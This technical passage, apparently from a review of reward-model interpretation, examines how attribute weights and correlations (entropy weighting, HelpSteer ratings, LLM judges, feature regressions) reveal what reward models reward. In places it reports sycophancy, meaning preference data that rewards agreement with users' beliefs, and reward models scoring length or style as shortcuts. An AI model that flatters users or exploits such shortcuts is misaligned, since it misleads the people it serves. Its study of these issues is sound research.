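| Equal weights | 85.5 | 77.7 |
| Random weights | 84.2 | 80.6 |
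| One random rule | 76.4 | 78.1 |

ENCORE had the highest overall accuracy with both models, but its gains came from different tasks. With Skywork, most of its lead over equal weights came from the Do Not Answer task, where accuracy rose from 79.4 to 91.9. The other four tasks changed by two points or less. With FsfairX, the largest gain was on harmless prompts that superficially resemble dangerous ones and that a model should answer. Accuracy on these rose from 42 to 68.8, but the original FsfairX reward model, without any separate rules, scored 78. Random weights also beat equal weights by almost three points with FsfairX. The results suggest that entropy weights can be useful for this set of rules, but they don't test the theorem. Testing it would require fitting weights with the Bradley-Terry loss and checking whether high-entropy rules ended up with small weights.

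A more serious problem is that ENCORE's formula favors rare attributes, because an attribute whose rating almost never changes has an entropy close to zero. Suppose a model scores three attributes from 0 to 1: the perfect binary rule described above, a flag that equals 1 for only 0.5% of responses, and an attribute whose rating is picked at random from five evenly spaced values.

| Attribute | Entropy | ENCORE weight |
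|---|---|---|
| Perfect binary rule | 0.69 | 0.33 |
| Rare flag | 0.03 | 0.46 |
| Random five-level rating | 1.61 | 0.21 |

The rare flag gets the largest weight without any evidence that it tracks preference. In most pairs this has no effect, because the flag is the same for both responses. But when the flag differs, its contribution of 0.46 outweighs the perfect rule's 0.33. That could be desirable if the flag marks a rare but severe safety violation, which Bradley-Terry training would tend to underweight, but it would be harmful if the flag responds to an odd phrase or an unusually long response. Entropy is the same in both cases. Li and colleagues interpret low entropy as a sign of confident, consistent ratings, but a reward model's confident predictions can also depend on response length.

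The theorem doesn't support the penalty for a rating that never changes. Every $\Delta_{k,i}$ for that rating is zero and so is the gradient, so Bradley-Terry training starting from zero would leave its weight at zero, while ENCORE would give it the highest possible weight. The strong correlation between entropy and accuracy among the ten safety rules probably doesn't extend this far either. The paper counts a tie as a mistake, so a rule whose rating never changed would have an accuracy of 0%, and the relationship would have to reverse somewhere before that point. Before giving a low-entropy attribute a large weight, developers could check how often its ratings differ within a pair and how often the difference agrees with the rater.

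## Correlation studies of attribute scores and ratings

Theory shows that noisy scores and overlapping attributes can push weight onto the wrong attribute, but not how noisy or overlapping real ratings are. Researchers can estimate noise and overlap from correlations, which require only a table of scores. Agreement between repeated measurements of one attribute, such as scores from two raters, estimates their reliability. Convergent validity is agreement between different methods of measuring the same attribute, such as human raters and an attribute predictor. Discriminant validity means that measurements of different attributes stay distinct. Reliability alone is not enough, because a program that reported word counts as "correctness" scores would be perfectly reliable without measuring correctness.

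### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

In 1959 the psychologists Campbell and Fiske proposed the multitrait-multimethod matrix to check all of this at once. It shows the correlation between every pair of measurements when at least two traits are each measured with at least two methods. The table below is an example for correctness and verbosity, with invented numbers. Reliabilities are in parentheses.

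| | Correctness, human | Verbosity, human | Correctness, predictor | Verbosity, predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness, human | (0.65) | | | |
| Verbosity, human | 0.10 | (0.50) | | |
| Correctness, predictor | 0.50 | 0.25 | (0.95) | |
| Verbosity, predictor | 0.12 | 0.55 | 0.60 | (0.95) |

The predictor's scores correlate with human ratings of the same attribute at 0.50 for correctness and 0.55 for verbosity. This is evidence of convergent validity, since both values are well above the correlations of 0.12 and 0.25 found when attribute and method both differ. But the predictor's two scores correlate with each other at 0.60, more strongly than either correlates with the human rating of its own attribute. By Campbell and Fiske's criteria, that counts against discriminant validity.

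Noise in the human ratings accounts for part of this. If two measurements have independent errors, their correlation cannot exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities. For human and predicted correctness, that ceiling is $\sqrt{0.65 \times 0.95} \approx 0.79$. Dividing the observed 0.50 by the ceiling gives 0.64, an estimate of the correlation without noise. The same correction barely changes the correlation between the predictor's correctness and verbosity scores, which becomes 0.63, nearly equal to the corrected correlation between human and predicted correctness. In the human ratings, however, the corrected correlation between correctness and verbosity is only 0.18. The predictor separates the two attributes much less than people do, as expected if its correctness score partly tracks length.

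The test works only if the methods are really different. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) applies such a matrix to personality questionnaires for language models. Its main criterion is human ratings of the models' behavior, because language-model judges may share biases with the models they rate. For the same reason, agreement with another language model adds little credibility to a predictor trained on GPT-4's ratings. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) argues that research on language-model judges has focused on convergent validity and on whether outputs look plausible, with limited attention to whether the scores measure the intended property.

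### Human ratings in HelpSteer and HelpSteer2

The HelpSteer and HelpSteer2 papers both report each attribute's correlation with the overall helpfulness rating. The HelpSteer2 paper also reports each attribute's correlation with response length in characters.

| Correlation with helpfulness | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.853 | 0.943 |
| Coherence | 0.635 | 0.498 |
| Complexity | 0.236 | 0.181 |
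| Verbosity | 0.256 | 0.060 |
| Response length | 0.195 | 0.085 |

Length correlates only weakly with helpfulness, and would explain about 4% of its variance in HelpSteer and less than 1% in HelpSteer2. Wang and colleagues interpret the weaker correlations for verbosity and complexity in HelpSteer2 as a sign that its annotators were less influenced by these attributes, which they consider good for training reward models.

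That may be right, but the two datasets differ in many other ways. In HelpSteer, a single in-house model wrote all four responses to each prompt, and one annotator rated each response independently of the others. HelpSteer2 has two responses per prompt, always from different sources, which include several generations of Nvidia models, Mixtral and human writers. At least three annotators rated the two responses one after the other. Most prompts come from conversations that ChatGPT users chose to share, and responses average 1,493 characters, up from 497. The researchers and their data vendor also excluded about half of all annotations, many of them because raters disagreed. Less noise would normally strengthen correlations, so it could help explain the increase for correctness but not the decrease for length. Any of the other changes could have contributed to that decrease.

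For the first dataset, Wang and colleagues report that correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity together explain 73.0% of the variance in helpfulness, and that each contributes significantly. Correctness alone explains 72.7%, the square of its 0.8525 correlation with helpfulness. The other three attributes together add only about 0.3 percentage points, and their contributions are statistically significant because the dataset has 37,120 responses.

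This small increase also shows roughly how the attributes correlate with one another. If coherence adds almost nothing once correctness is known, its correlation of 0.635 with helpfulness must come almost entirely from its overlap with correctness. The published figures imply that correctness correlates with coherence at 0.69 to 0.79, with complexity at 0.21 to 0.35, and with verbosity at 0.23 to 0.37. Human raters in HelpSteer therefore separated correctness from verbosity fairly well, but not from coherence.

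### Reliability and variation between prompts

HelpSteer2 has several annotators per response, so their agreement can be measured. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) did this in *Poolwise*, a study of reward models that select training data from many prompts. They also calculated the share of each attribute's variance that lies between prompts. A share of 1 would mean that all responses to a prompt get the same rating, and a share of 0 would mean that knowing the prompt doesn't help predict the rating.

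| Attribute | Reliability of one rater, HelpSteer2 | Share between prompts, HelpSteer2 | Share between prompts, HelpSteer | Correlation between two responses to one prompt, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.62 | 0.02 | 0.24 | −0.08 |
| Correctness | 0.63 | 0.07 | 0.29 | −0.01 |
| Coherence | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| Complexity | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Verbosity | 0.44 | 0.00 | 0.46 | 0.02 |

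At a reliability of 0.26, about three quarters of the variance in one annotator's coherence ratings is noise. Averaging the ratings of three annotators would raise the reliability to only 0.51. Reliability can be this low even when annotators are careful, because it compares real variation with noise. Nearly every response in HelpSteer2 is coherent, so there is little real variation to detect. With a noise variance of 1, for example, reducing an attribute's true variance from 1 to 0.25 lowers its reliability from 0.5 to 0.2. Ratings of rare attributes will therefore tend to be less reliable, even when raters are equally careful about every attribute.

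The 0.943 correlation between helpfulness and correctness also looks suspiciously high given these reliabilities. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski estimate that the average of three helpfulness ratings has a reliability of 0.73. If correctness is about as reliable and the errors are independent, the two attributes cannot correlate above about 0.73. The published labels use only the three annotations that agree most, and a single rater's reliability among those is 0.78, which raises the limit to about 0.91. The observed correlation exceeds both limits. The most likely reason is that annotators' errors on the two ratings are correlated, as they would be if an overall impression of the response influenced both (the halo effect).

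Complexity has a different problem, which is that 64% of its variance is between prompts. A predictor that read only the prompt and output the average complexity of responses to it could therefore reach a correlation of $\sqrt{0.64} = 0.80$ with the human ratings. Like the invented humor predictor that recognized only the topic, it would still be useless for choosing between two responses to the same prompt.

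The two responses in a pair also seldom differ in complexity. HelpSteer2's complexity ratings have a standard deviation of 0.70 and a correlation of 0.65 between responses to the same prompt, so the average squared difference between paired responses is $2 \times 0.70^2 \times (1 - 0.65) \approx 0.34$. The published ratings are whole numbers, so any pair that differs has a squared difference of at least 1, and at most about a third of the pairs can differ. By the definition used here, complexity is a rare attribute in this dataset, even though every response has some level of it.

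Some of the variation that seems to come from prompts may come from annotators. The same people rated both responses to a prompt, so a rater who tends to give high complexity scores would raise both. A single-rater reliability of 0.31 implies 0.57 for an average of three, which is lower than the 0.65 correlation between paired responses. Shared raters would explain the discrepancy, although the calculation is uncertain because the annotations were filtered. If so, a predictor using only the prompt would do somewhat worse than 0.80, but complexity would not separate the responses in a pair any more often.

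Reward models' scores also cluster by prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski scored HelpSteer2's validation responses with six reward models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Between 34% and 64% of the variance in the scores lay between prompts, compared with roughly none in the human helpfulness ratings. This isn't surprising for models trained only on preference pairs, because the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't limit between-prompt variance. But the share was also 51% for ArmoRM's helpfulness head, which its developers fitted to absolute ratings, and 81% for its combined reward.

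ArmoRM's clustering persisted when the researchers replaced every prompt with the same generic instruction. The helpfulness head's share was 59%, compared with 51% with the original prompts, so something in the responses must be responsible, perhaps their subject or the kind of text they contain. Length is not the main cause, since adjusting for it lowered the 51% share only to 46%. The head does use the prompt for other purposes, because 99% of the time it scored a response higher with its own prompt than with any of four random ones.

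Scores that cluster by prompt can be useful for choosing data across prompts. In the original HelpSteer, human helpfulness ratings do vary between prompts. Subtracting an estimate of each prompt's average ArmoRM score before keeping the top 30% of responses lowered the average human rating of the selected responses by 0.13 points on the scale from 0 to 4.

### Language-model judges whose criteria merge

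Developers often save money by using language models instead of people to rate attributes, so it matters whether the models can distinguish between them. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng et al., 2025) tested GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5-Turbo, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1-32B as judges on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user queries. In a single output, each judge compared a response with a baseline on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict. Rank correlations between most pairs of criteria exceeded 0.93, despite instructions not to mix them.

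Feuer and colleagues also measured discriminant validity with the heterotrait-monotrait ratio,

$$\text{HTMT}_{ij} = \frac{\overline{|r|}_{ij}}{\sqrt{\overline{|r|}_{ii}\;\overline{|r|}_{jj}}}.$$

The numerator is the average absolute correlation between scores on criterion $i$ and criterion $j$ across the benchmark's questions. The denominator contains the corresponding averages within each criterion. Suppose correctness scores on different questions correlate at 0.40, style scores do too, and correctness on one question correlates with style on another at 0.38. The ratio is then 0.95, meaning that scores correlate almost as strongly between the two criteria as within each one. The paper uses 0.85 as its threshold for concern.

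Correctness, completeness and style all had excellent internal consistency, with a Cronbach's alpha of about 0.90 or more. Alpha is a standard measure of how consistent scores are across a set of questions, but it can be high on a long benchmark even when the correlations are weak. With 500 questions, it reaches 0.90 if scores on different questions have an average correlation of only 0.02. Alpha also cannot show which property the questions measure in common.

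Correlations above 0.93 could arise without any halo if they are calculated from averages for whole models, because a stronger model is likely to be more correct, more complete and better written. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) avoids this problem in an earlier analysis of 12,000 individual judgments from GPT-4o on the same benchmark. It uses factor analysis, a method for finding a few underlying variables that could produce the observed correlations. Correctness, completeness and style all had loadings of 0.80 to 0.84 on one factor, which the researchers named Quality, whereas conciseness loaded mostly on another. The published loadings imply that the first three criteria correlate with one another at about 0.81 to 0.90. These correlations are a little lower than the later figures, but a regression would still have great difficulty dividing weight among scores that overlap this much.

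In the same analysis, safety correlated with almost none of the other attributes, and the factors explained only 4% of its variance. Weak correlations can indicate good discriminant validity, but they can also arise if few of the benchmark's queries raise a safety issue, because most safety scores would then be ties and the rest might be largely noise. Feuer and colleagues found that safety scores were less consistent for some judges and more often missing. A low correlation with other attributes is therefore poor evidence that a predictor has isolated a rare attribute.

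Human raters merge criteria too, as the HelpSteer2 ratings suggest, so a high correlation doesn't show that language models are worse. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 language models score 2,377 student essays in Portuguese and English. He measured halo as the correlation left between a judge's sub-scores after a statistical model had accounted for essay quality and the judge's strictness. His planned comparison suggested that the models showed at least as much halo as trained people, but it compared scores from different essay tests. On the same test, no model showed more halo than the more halo-prone of the two human raters, and Sunkavalli considers it an open question whether models show more halo than people.

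In the same study, producing each sub-score in a separate call roughly halved the halo. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also has its judges score one criterion at a time in its main runs, citing research on halo in human ratings that goes back to 1920. A survey, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), warns that each criterion added to a rubric creates more ways for the criteria to interfere with one another. When Feuer and colleagues tried separate calls, however, the raw scores changed considerably but the ranking of the models stayed the same, and they concluded that scoring the criteria together was not the cause of the problems they had found. The two results are compatible, since halving the halo could leave the ranking unchanged.

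The reliability of language-model judges also varies by criterion. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026), reliability for naturalness, coherence and engagingness in conversations ranged from 0.70 to 0.87, and no model was acceptably consistent on every criterion. More detailed descriptions of the criteria improved consistency. Judges can also disagree widely even when their correlations with human scores are similar. Sunkavalli's judges all had correlations between 0.47 and 0.56, yet two of them differed by an average of 219 points on a scale from 0 to 1,000. A constant difference in strictness cancels out when one judge scores both responses in a pair, but not when a developer trains one predictor on ratings from several judges.

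### What a correlation with length can mean

ArmoRM's developers found that most of its attributes correlate with verbosity, but such a correlation is not necessarily a shortcut. In HelpSteer, Wang and colleagues define correctness as including all pertinent facts without errors, so a response that leaves out a necessary fact is both shorter and less correct. They suggest that people may prefer longer responses because these contain more relevant information. If so, the correlation of 0.195 between length and helpfulness comes from useful content. But annotators might instead take length as a sign of effort and rate long responses higher on both correctness and helpfulness.

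Verbosity adds almost nothing to the prediction of helpfulness once correctness is in the regression. We would expect this result if length matters only through the facts it adds, but also if length inflates both ratings, because the correctness rating would already contain the bias. Controlling for correctness therefore can't show whether a correctness predictor that responds to length is partly detecting real differences in correctness or reproducing annotators' bias.

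Some correlations also follow from how researchers define their scores. Şenol, Agrawal and Liu (2026), in *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs*, checked six measures of reasoning for discriminant validity, and only 6 of the 15 pairs had a correlation below 0.50 in magnitude. One measure, robustness, counts only questions that the model originally answered correctly, so the researchers caution that its correlation with correctness is built in and reveals little about the models.

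Length can affect ratings even when its overall correlation with them is weak. Suppose that length and helpfulness correlate at 0.3 on prompts that call for detail and at −0.3 on prompts that call for a short answer. In a dataset with equal numbers of each, the overall correlation could be zero, although length predicts the rating within each group. HelpSteer2's correlation of 0.06 between verbosity and helpfulness is consistent with such an effect, and a gate that takes the prompt as input could exploit it.

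Agreement with human labels has the same weakness when used as evidence that a predictor has learned an attribute. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) tested judging rules that ignore the property the labels are supposed to capture. These rules still reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets. An attribute predictor that agrees with people 65% of the time may therefore have learned the attribute, or only something that tends to accompany it. Distinguishing the two possibilities requires changing one feature while keeping the other fixed, as the benchmark RM-Bench does by presenting the same answers in several styles.

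## Regression studies of what the weights show

Editing a response can change a single feature while keeping the rest fixed. Regression attempts the same thing statistically, by comparing many pairs of responses and estimating how much each attribute matters when the other attributes in the regression are equal. A regression on raters' choices gives attribute weights for predicting preferences, while a regression on a finished reward model's scores describes how that model scores text. Both hold constant only the attributes that researchers included, and only to the extent that those attributes are scored accurately.

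### Compositional preference models

Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs*, built reward models with 14 trainable weights, mainly to make them more robust under optimization. They prompted a language model to rate each response from 1 to 10 on 13 features, using a separate prompt for each, and added the response's length as a 14th feature. They standardized each feature to mean 0 and variance 1 across the training responses, then fitted a logistic regression to predict the human choice between two responses from the differences in their scores. They used cross-validation to choose the type and strength of a penalty on large weights.

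The team did this once with scores from GPT-3.5 and once with scores from Flan-T5-XL, an open model with 3 billion parameters. The table gives the weights for HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human preferences between assistant responses. Five features are named for a fault, such as "biased", but on their scales 1 means the fault is present and 10 means it is absent. The table describes every feature by the high end of its scale, so a positive weight always favors the quality listed.

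| A high score means | Weight, GPT-3.5 scores | Weight, Flan-T5 scores |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 0.246 | 0.037 |
| Enough detail | 0.235 | 0.244 |
| Factually correct | 0.187 | 0.227 |
| Easy to read, not too technical | 0.184 | −0.120 |
| Long | 0.101 | 0.075 |
| Specific | 0.094 | 0.106 |
| Unbiased | 0.086 | 0.178 |
| Relevant | 0.071 | −0.056 |
| Easy to understand | 0.069 | 0.124 |
| Considers the user's context | 0.043 | 0.420 |
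| Not too long | 0.016 | 0.081 |
| Not repetitive | 0.014 | 0.015 |
| Understands the user's intent | −0.008 | 0.024 |
| Considers the user's individual preferences | −0.056 | −0.042 |

Detail, factual correctness and specificity have similar weights in both columns. But context has almost ten times as much weight with Flan-T5's scores as with GPT-3.5's, helpfulness has less than a sixth as much, and readability's weight changes sign. Go and colleagues say the order of the weights is generally consistent except for a few features. The rank correlation between the columns is only 0.27, though it rises to 0.71 without helpfulness, readability and context. Both columns are based on human choices from the same dataset, so the differences must come mostly from the language models that supplied the scores.

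Helpfulness is important despite its small weight in the Flan-T5 column. Go and colleagues had models with different numbers of features each pick the best of 16 candidate responses, then had Claude 2 compare each pick with a randomly chosen candidate. The pick won 70.7% of the time when the model used only the helpfulness score, 75.4% with six features, and 74.2% with all 14. The standard errors are about 3 points, so helpfulness alone did nearly as well as the full set. It gets little weight in the full model because the other features contain much of the same information. The penalty also affects how weight is divided among overlapping features. A penalty on squared weights tends to split weight between near-duplicates, whereas a penalty on absolute weights may give almost all of it to one of them.

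The positive weights on "long" and "not too long" are compatible, since a model can score longer responses higher and still, between two of equal length, give the higher score to the one that seems less padded. The negative weight on considering the user's individual preferences is harder to explain. Raters may dislike tailored responses, or the score may reflect something else once the model has accounted for helpfulness and context. The prompt's wording could also be the cause, because the question is whether the response "fails to consider" these preferences, but responses that do consider them get a 10. However, the prompts for bias and context have the same reversed wording, and both features have positive weights. The paper gives no standard errors, so these small negative values could also be noise.

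Go and colleagues tested whether overall scores were stable by training two models on separate sets of 10,000 pairs. The models' scores stayed close, even for responses selected from 256 candidates using one model's scores. Around 500 training pairs were enough for this consistency. But two models could score responses almost identically and still differ in which of two correlated features they weight more heavily. If two standardized features correlate at 0.9, moving 0.1 of weight from one to the other typically changes a response's score by only about 0.045.

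The attribute with the largest weight does not always contribute most to an individual decision. In one of the paper's examples, the prompt is a question about what a person can create with Java. One response explains that Java is designed for creating computer applications, and the other is just the word "Robots". Helpfulness has the largest weight in the GPT-3.5 model, but it contributes only 0.17 to the longer response's lead. Factuality contributes 0.42 because the two responses' factuality scores are much further apart.

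### Which features predict human choices

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, ran a similar regression to find out what human preference data reward, not to build a reward model. They sampled 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and had GPT-4 compare the responses on 24 features, including truthfulness, empathy, humor and agreement with the user's beliefs. Each feature $\phi_i$ is +1 if response A has more of it, −1 if B does, and 0 if they tie. The model is

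$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i\Big), \qquad \alpha_i \sim \text{Laplace}(0,\ 0.01).$$

This is a Bayesian logistic regression with a Laplace prior, which encodes the assumption that each effect $\alpha_i$ is probably close to zero and equally likely to be positive or negative. Combining the prior with the data gives a posterior distribution, which shows how plausible each possible effect is.

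The largest effects were about 6 percentage points, meaning that a response with more of the feature would win about 56% of the time if the two responses tied on everything else. This corresponds to a weight of about 0.24. Agreement with the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features, although authoritativeness was sometimes more predictive. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to win.

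The regression predicted 71.3% of choices correctly on 1,000 held-out pairs, compared with about 72% for a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data. The margin of error on 1,000 pairs is about 3 points, so the two are roughly equal. GPT-4's labels therefore seem to contain most of the information that the preference model could use. But high accuracy doesn't show that the regression weighted the features correctly.

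Sharma and colleagues checked this by looking at correlations among the estimated effects. The strongest was −0.3, between agreement with beliefs the user states and agreement with beliefs the user implies. They considered the separate effects unreliable and reported the combined effect instead. Combining them is sensible, but it also helps agreement rank highly, because they kept other similar features, such as "friendly" and "polite", separate.

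All the other correlations were weaker, which Sharma and colleagues took as a sign that they had enough data to separate the features. But features can overlap a lot even when these pairwise correlations are weak. In a linear regression, the correlation between two estimated effects depends on how strongly the two features correlate after accounting for all the others. If ten features all correlate with one another at 0.8, each pair of estimated effects correlates at only −0.11, yet the overlap more than doubles the standard error of every effect.

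As a more direct check, Sharma and colleagues refitted the model six times, leaving out a different sixth of the data each time, and found consistent trends. This is reassuring, though any two refits share 80% of their data. They also removed features one at a time to see how much an unobserved feature might matter, and the main trends held again. But response length is not among the 24 features. The closest is conciseness, which GPT-4 judged by whether a response stays on topic and avoids unnecessary words. Removing conciseness does not show how adding length would change the results.

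Sharma and colleagues also argue that occasional labeling errors are not a serious problem because the dataset is large. A larger dataset makes the estimates more precise but does not remove the bias from noisy scores. Labels from Claude 2 gave qualitatively similar results, which is better evidence, though the two models could share some errors.

The prior creates a separate problem for rare attributes by shrinking their estimated effects more than those of common ones. Suppose a feature differs in only 75 of the 15,000 pairs, and the response with more of it wins all 75. Analyzed alone, the feature would have a posterior median effect of about 0.005, or a 50.1% chance of winning. An effect of 0.2 on a feature that differs in half the pairs would shrink only to about 0.15. Sharma and colleagues chose the prior's width by its accuracy on held-out pairs, and this accuracy hardly depends on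 features that rarely differ. A small estimated effect for humor, for example, could mean either that raters don't care about humor or that few pairs differ in it.

### Feature imprints in a finished reward model

Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, used reward scores as the outcome instead of human choices. They had GPT-4 Turbo label the responses in HH-RLHF's 160,800 pairs as having or lacking 19 features. Helpfulness and harmlessness are "target" features, which training is supposed to reward. The other 17 are "spoiler" features, such as eloquence and positive sentiment, which the reward model might learn to reward by accident. The regression is

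$$r(t) = \alpha_i + \sum_{\tau} \beta_\tau\, t(\tau) + \varepsilon,$$

where $r(t)$ is the reward for text $t$ and $t(\tau)$ is 1 if the text has feature $\tau$ and 0 otherwise. The coefficient $\beta_\tau$ is the feature imprint, the number of points by which the reward differs between texts with and without the feature when their other labels match. The intercept $\alpha_i$ is specific to each prompt, so it removes any effect that the prompt has on both responses. With two responses per prompt, this is the same as regressing the difference in reward on the differences in labels.

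Revel and colleagues compared two versions of a reward model from OpenAssistant, the project behind the volunteer-built dataset. The earlier version was trained on three other datasets, and the later one on those three plus HH-RLHF. The imprint of harmlessness rose from −0.85 to 2.09, and the imprint of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. Both versions' rewards span 14 to 15 points, so a change of scale is unlikely to explain the shift.

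This comparison is more informative than a single set of coefficients because the texts and labels are the same for both versions, so the change must come from the reward models. It is less certain what the later version learned. For example, harmless responses may also tend to be cautious in tone. If none of the other labels captures caution, a model that had learned to reward it would show a larger harmlessness imprint.

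To limit overlap between features, Revel and colleagues removed any feature with a variance inflation factor above 5. This factor is $1/(1-R^2)$, where $R^2$ is the share of the feature's variance that the other features can predict. The cutoff keeps features with up to 80% of their variance predictable from the rest. Their standard errors can be 2.2 times as large as they would be without overlap. The paper also reports that some labels changed when a different language model assigned them.

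In 73% of the pairs, GPT-4 Turbo found no difference between the responses in either helpfulness or harmlessness, so these pairs provide no direct information about the two target features. The remaining 27% amount to about 43,000 pairs, but a similar regression on a small dataset could have very few to work with.

### Combining the HelpSteer2 scores

Some published weights were tuned on a benchmark instead of estimated by regression. Wang and colleagues tuned their HelpSteer2 weights of 0.65 for helpfulness, 0.8 for correctness and 0.45 for coherence on a single benchmark, RewardBench. They don't present these weights as estimates of what people value. They used the combined score to select the best and worst of ten responses to each prompt as training pairs, and as the reward in reinforcement learning.

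The weights also need adjusting for the spread of each attribute. Human ratings in HelpSteer2 have a standard deviation of 1.27 for both helpfulness and correctness but only 0.65 for coherence. Multiplying each weight by its attribute's standard deviation gives 0.83, 1.02 and 0.29. Coherence has more than half the weight of correctness, but a typical difference in coherence moves the score less than a third as much, assuming the model's predictions vary about as much as the human ratings.

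This score leaves out complexity and verbosity. Suppose a developer added them and a search gave complexity a weight of +0.5 and verbosity a weight of −0.4. It would be tempting to conclude that the model likes complex responses and dislikes long ones. But complex responses are often long, and when two attributes correlate, their weights have to be read together. With $c$ for complexity and $v$ for verbosity, both standardized,

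$$0.5\,c - 0.4\,v = 0.05\,(c + v) + 0.45\,(c - v).$$

A response that is one unit higher on both complexity and length gains only 0.1. The model mainly rewards complexity relative to length, which might reflect a preference for dense, informative writing.

If complexity and verbosity correlate at 0.8, this part of the reward is uncorrelated with verbosity, because the extra complexity of longer responses offsets the verbosity penalty on average. At a correlation of 0.9, longer responses would get slightly higher rewards on average despite the negative weight on verbosity.

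The difference between two correlated scores is also less reliable than either score. If both scores have a reliability of 0.9, independent errors and a correlation of 0.8, the reliability of $c - v$ is only 0.5. A pair of large weights with opposite signs can therefore depend heavily on noise.

### Discovering features instead of naming them

All these studies start with a list of attributes, so they can miss anything that isn't on it. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) introduced WIMHF, a method that finds the features automatically. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that represents each input as a combination of a few features from a larger learned set. Here the input is the difference between two responses' embeddings, the vectors that summarize their meaning. A language model then describes each feature in words.

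*What's In My Human Feedback?* (WIMHF) separates the preferences that a dataset can measure from those that its annotators express. This distinction matters for rare attributes, since annotators may have strong opinions about humor that a dataset without jokes cannot reveal. In seven datasets, WIMHF identified a small number of features that people can interpret. Movva and colleagues report that users of LMArena, a website where people vote between two models' responses, tend to vote against refusals, often in favor of toxic content. A developer who listed only qualities such as correctness and clarity would have missed this preference.

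Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, applied the method to language models that act as judges. They used 27,734 pairs from three human preference datasets and trained an autoencoder with 32 features, about four of which are active for any one pair. GPT-5.1 named each feature based on the five pairs that activated it most strongly. A smaller model then used each name to predict which response in other pairs had more of the feature, and only 18 of the 32 names passed this test.

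To measure how much each feature matters, Wedgwood and colleagues used the length-controlled win-rate difference from WIMHF. For feature $j$, they kept only the pairs in which it was active. They set $D_{ij}$ to 1 if response 1 in pair $i$ had more of the feature and to 0 if response 0 did. With $x_i$ as the standardized difference in word count, they fitted

$$P(y_i = 1) = \sigma(\alpha_j + \beta_j D_{ij} + \gamma_j x_i),$$

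where $y_i = 1$ means that the judge preferred response 1. The win-rate difference is the average change in this probability when $D_{ij}$ switches from 0 to 1 and the length difference stays the same:

$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{|I_j|}\sum_{i \in I_j}\big[p_{ij}(1) - p_{ij}(0)\big].$$

Here $I_j$ is the set of pairs in which the feature is active, and $p_{ij}(1)$ and $p_{ij}(0)$ are the fitted probabilities for pair $i$ with $D_{ij}$ set to 1 and to 0. Suppose $\alpha_j$ is −0.2, $\beta_j$ is 0.4 and $\gamma_j$ is 0.5. For responses of equal length, the feature raises the probability of winning from 45% to 55%. If response 1 is two standard deviations longer, the probability rises from 69% to 77%. $\Delta_j$ is the average of such changes over the pairs in $I_j$.

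The win-rate difference is easier to understand than a raw coefficient, and because it uses only pairs in which the feature is active, a strong effect isn't diluted when the feature is uncommon. But it ignores how strongly the feature is active. The paper's main text says the other features are held constant, yet the formula in its appendix controls only for length. If two features often occur together, each one's win-rate difference can include part of the other's effect.

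Wedgwood and colleagues found that the win-rate difference for fulfilling harmful requests instead of refusing was about six percentage points lower for GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 than for people. All three language models favored responses that focus on concrete structures and measurable processes over flexibility, while people favored flexibility.

However, the interpretable features missed a lot. They scored 0.61 to 0.66 at predicting the language models' judgments, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Neural networks trained directly on those judgments scored 0.81 to 0.84, but at most six of their features could be named reliably. Discovery therefore reduces the problem of missing attributes but does not eliminate it. Rare attributes are especially easy to miss because an autoencoder with only 32 features will mostly learn differences that appear in many pairs.

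### What a length control does and doesn't remove

Controlling for length removes a shortcut only if the shortcut works through length in the way the regression assumes. The table gives four invented cases in which a developer fits a weight to a "correctness" score. In each case, the score is an equal mix of noise and some other quantity, which is exactly what raters care about. Citations and correctness both correlate with length at 0.6, and the weights come from least squares.

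| What the score tracks and raters want | Weight without length | Weight with length added |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.50 | 0 |
| Citations | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Correctness | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Length on half the prompts, brevity on the rest | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The control works perfectly in the first row. In the second, the score is a shortcut for citations, and most of its weight remains because citations are only partly related to length. The third row has the same result even though the score measures correctness. The second and third cases differ only in the names of their variables, so no regression on these scores could distinguish them.

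The length control has no effect in the last row. The score is closely related to length, but in opposite directions for the two kinds of prompt, so its overall correlation with length is zero. Fitting a separate length effect for each kind of prompt would reduce the score's weight to zero.

Controlling for length can also remove much of a real improvement when a response is longer because it includes more necessary facts. On questions from a Reddit forum for academics, Wedgwood and colleagues found that many of the features they discovered were stand-ins for wordiness and formality. Adding word count to a regression on such a feature doesn't make the feature measure something else.

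### Checks for a fitted weight

Anyone with the attribute scores and preference labels can run several quick checks. The simplest is to count the pairs in which the attribute differs. When Wang and colleagues turned HelpSteer2's training ratings into preference pairs, they dropped every pair with tied helpfulness ratings and kept 7,221, or about 71%. Complexity ratings are less spread out than helpfulness ratings, with a standard deviation of 0.70 compared with 1.27, so complexity probably has more ties. Another check is to count how often the response with more of the attribute is the shorter one. If humor differs in 50 pairs and the funnier response is longer in 45 of them, raters chose between humor and length in only five.

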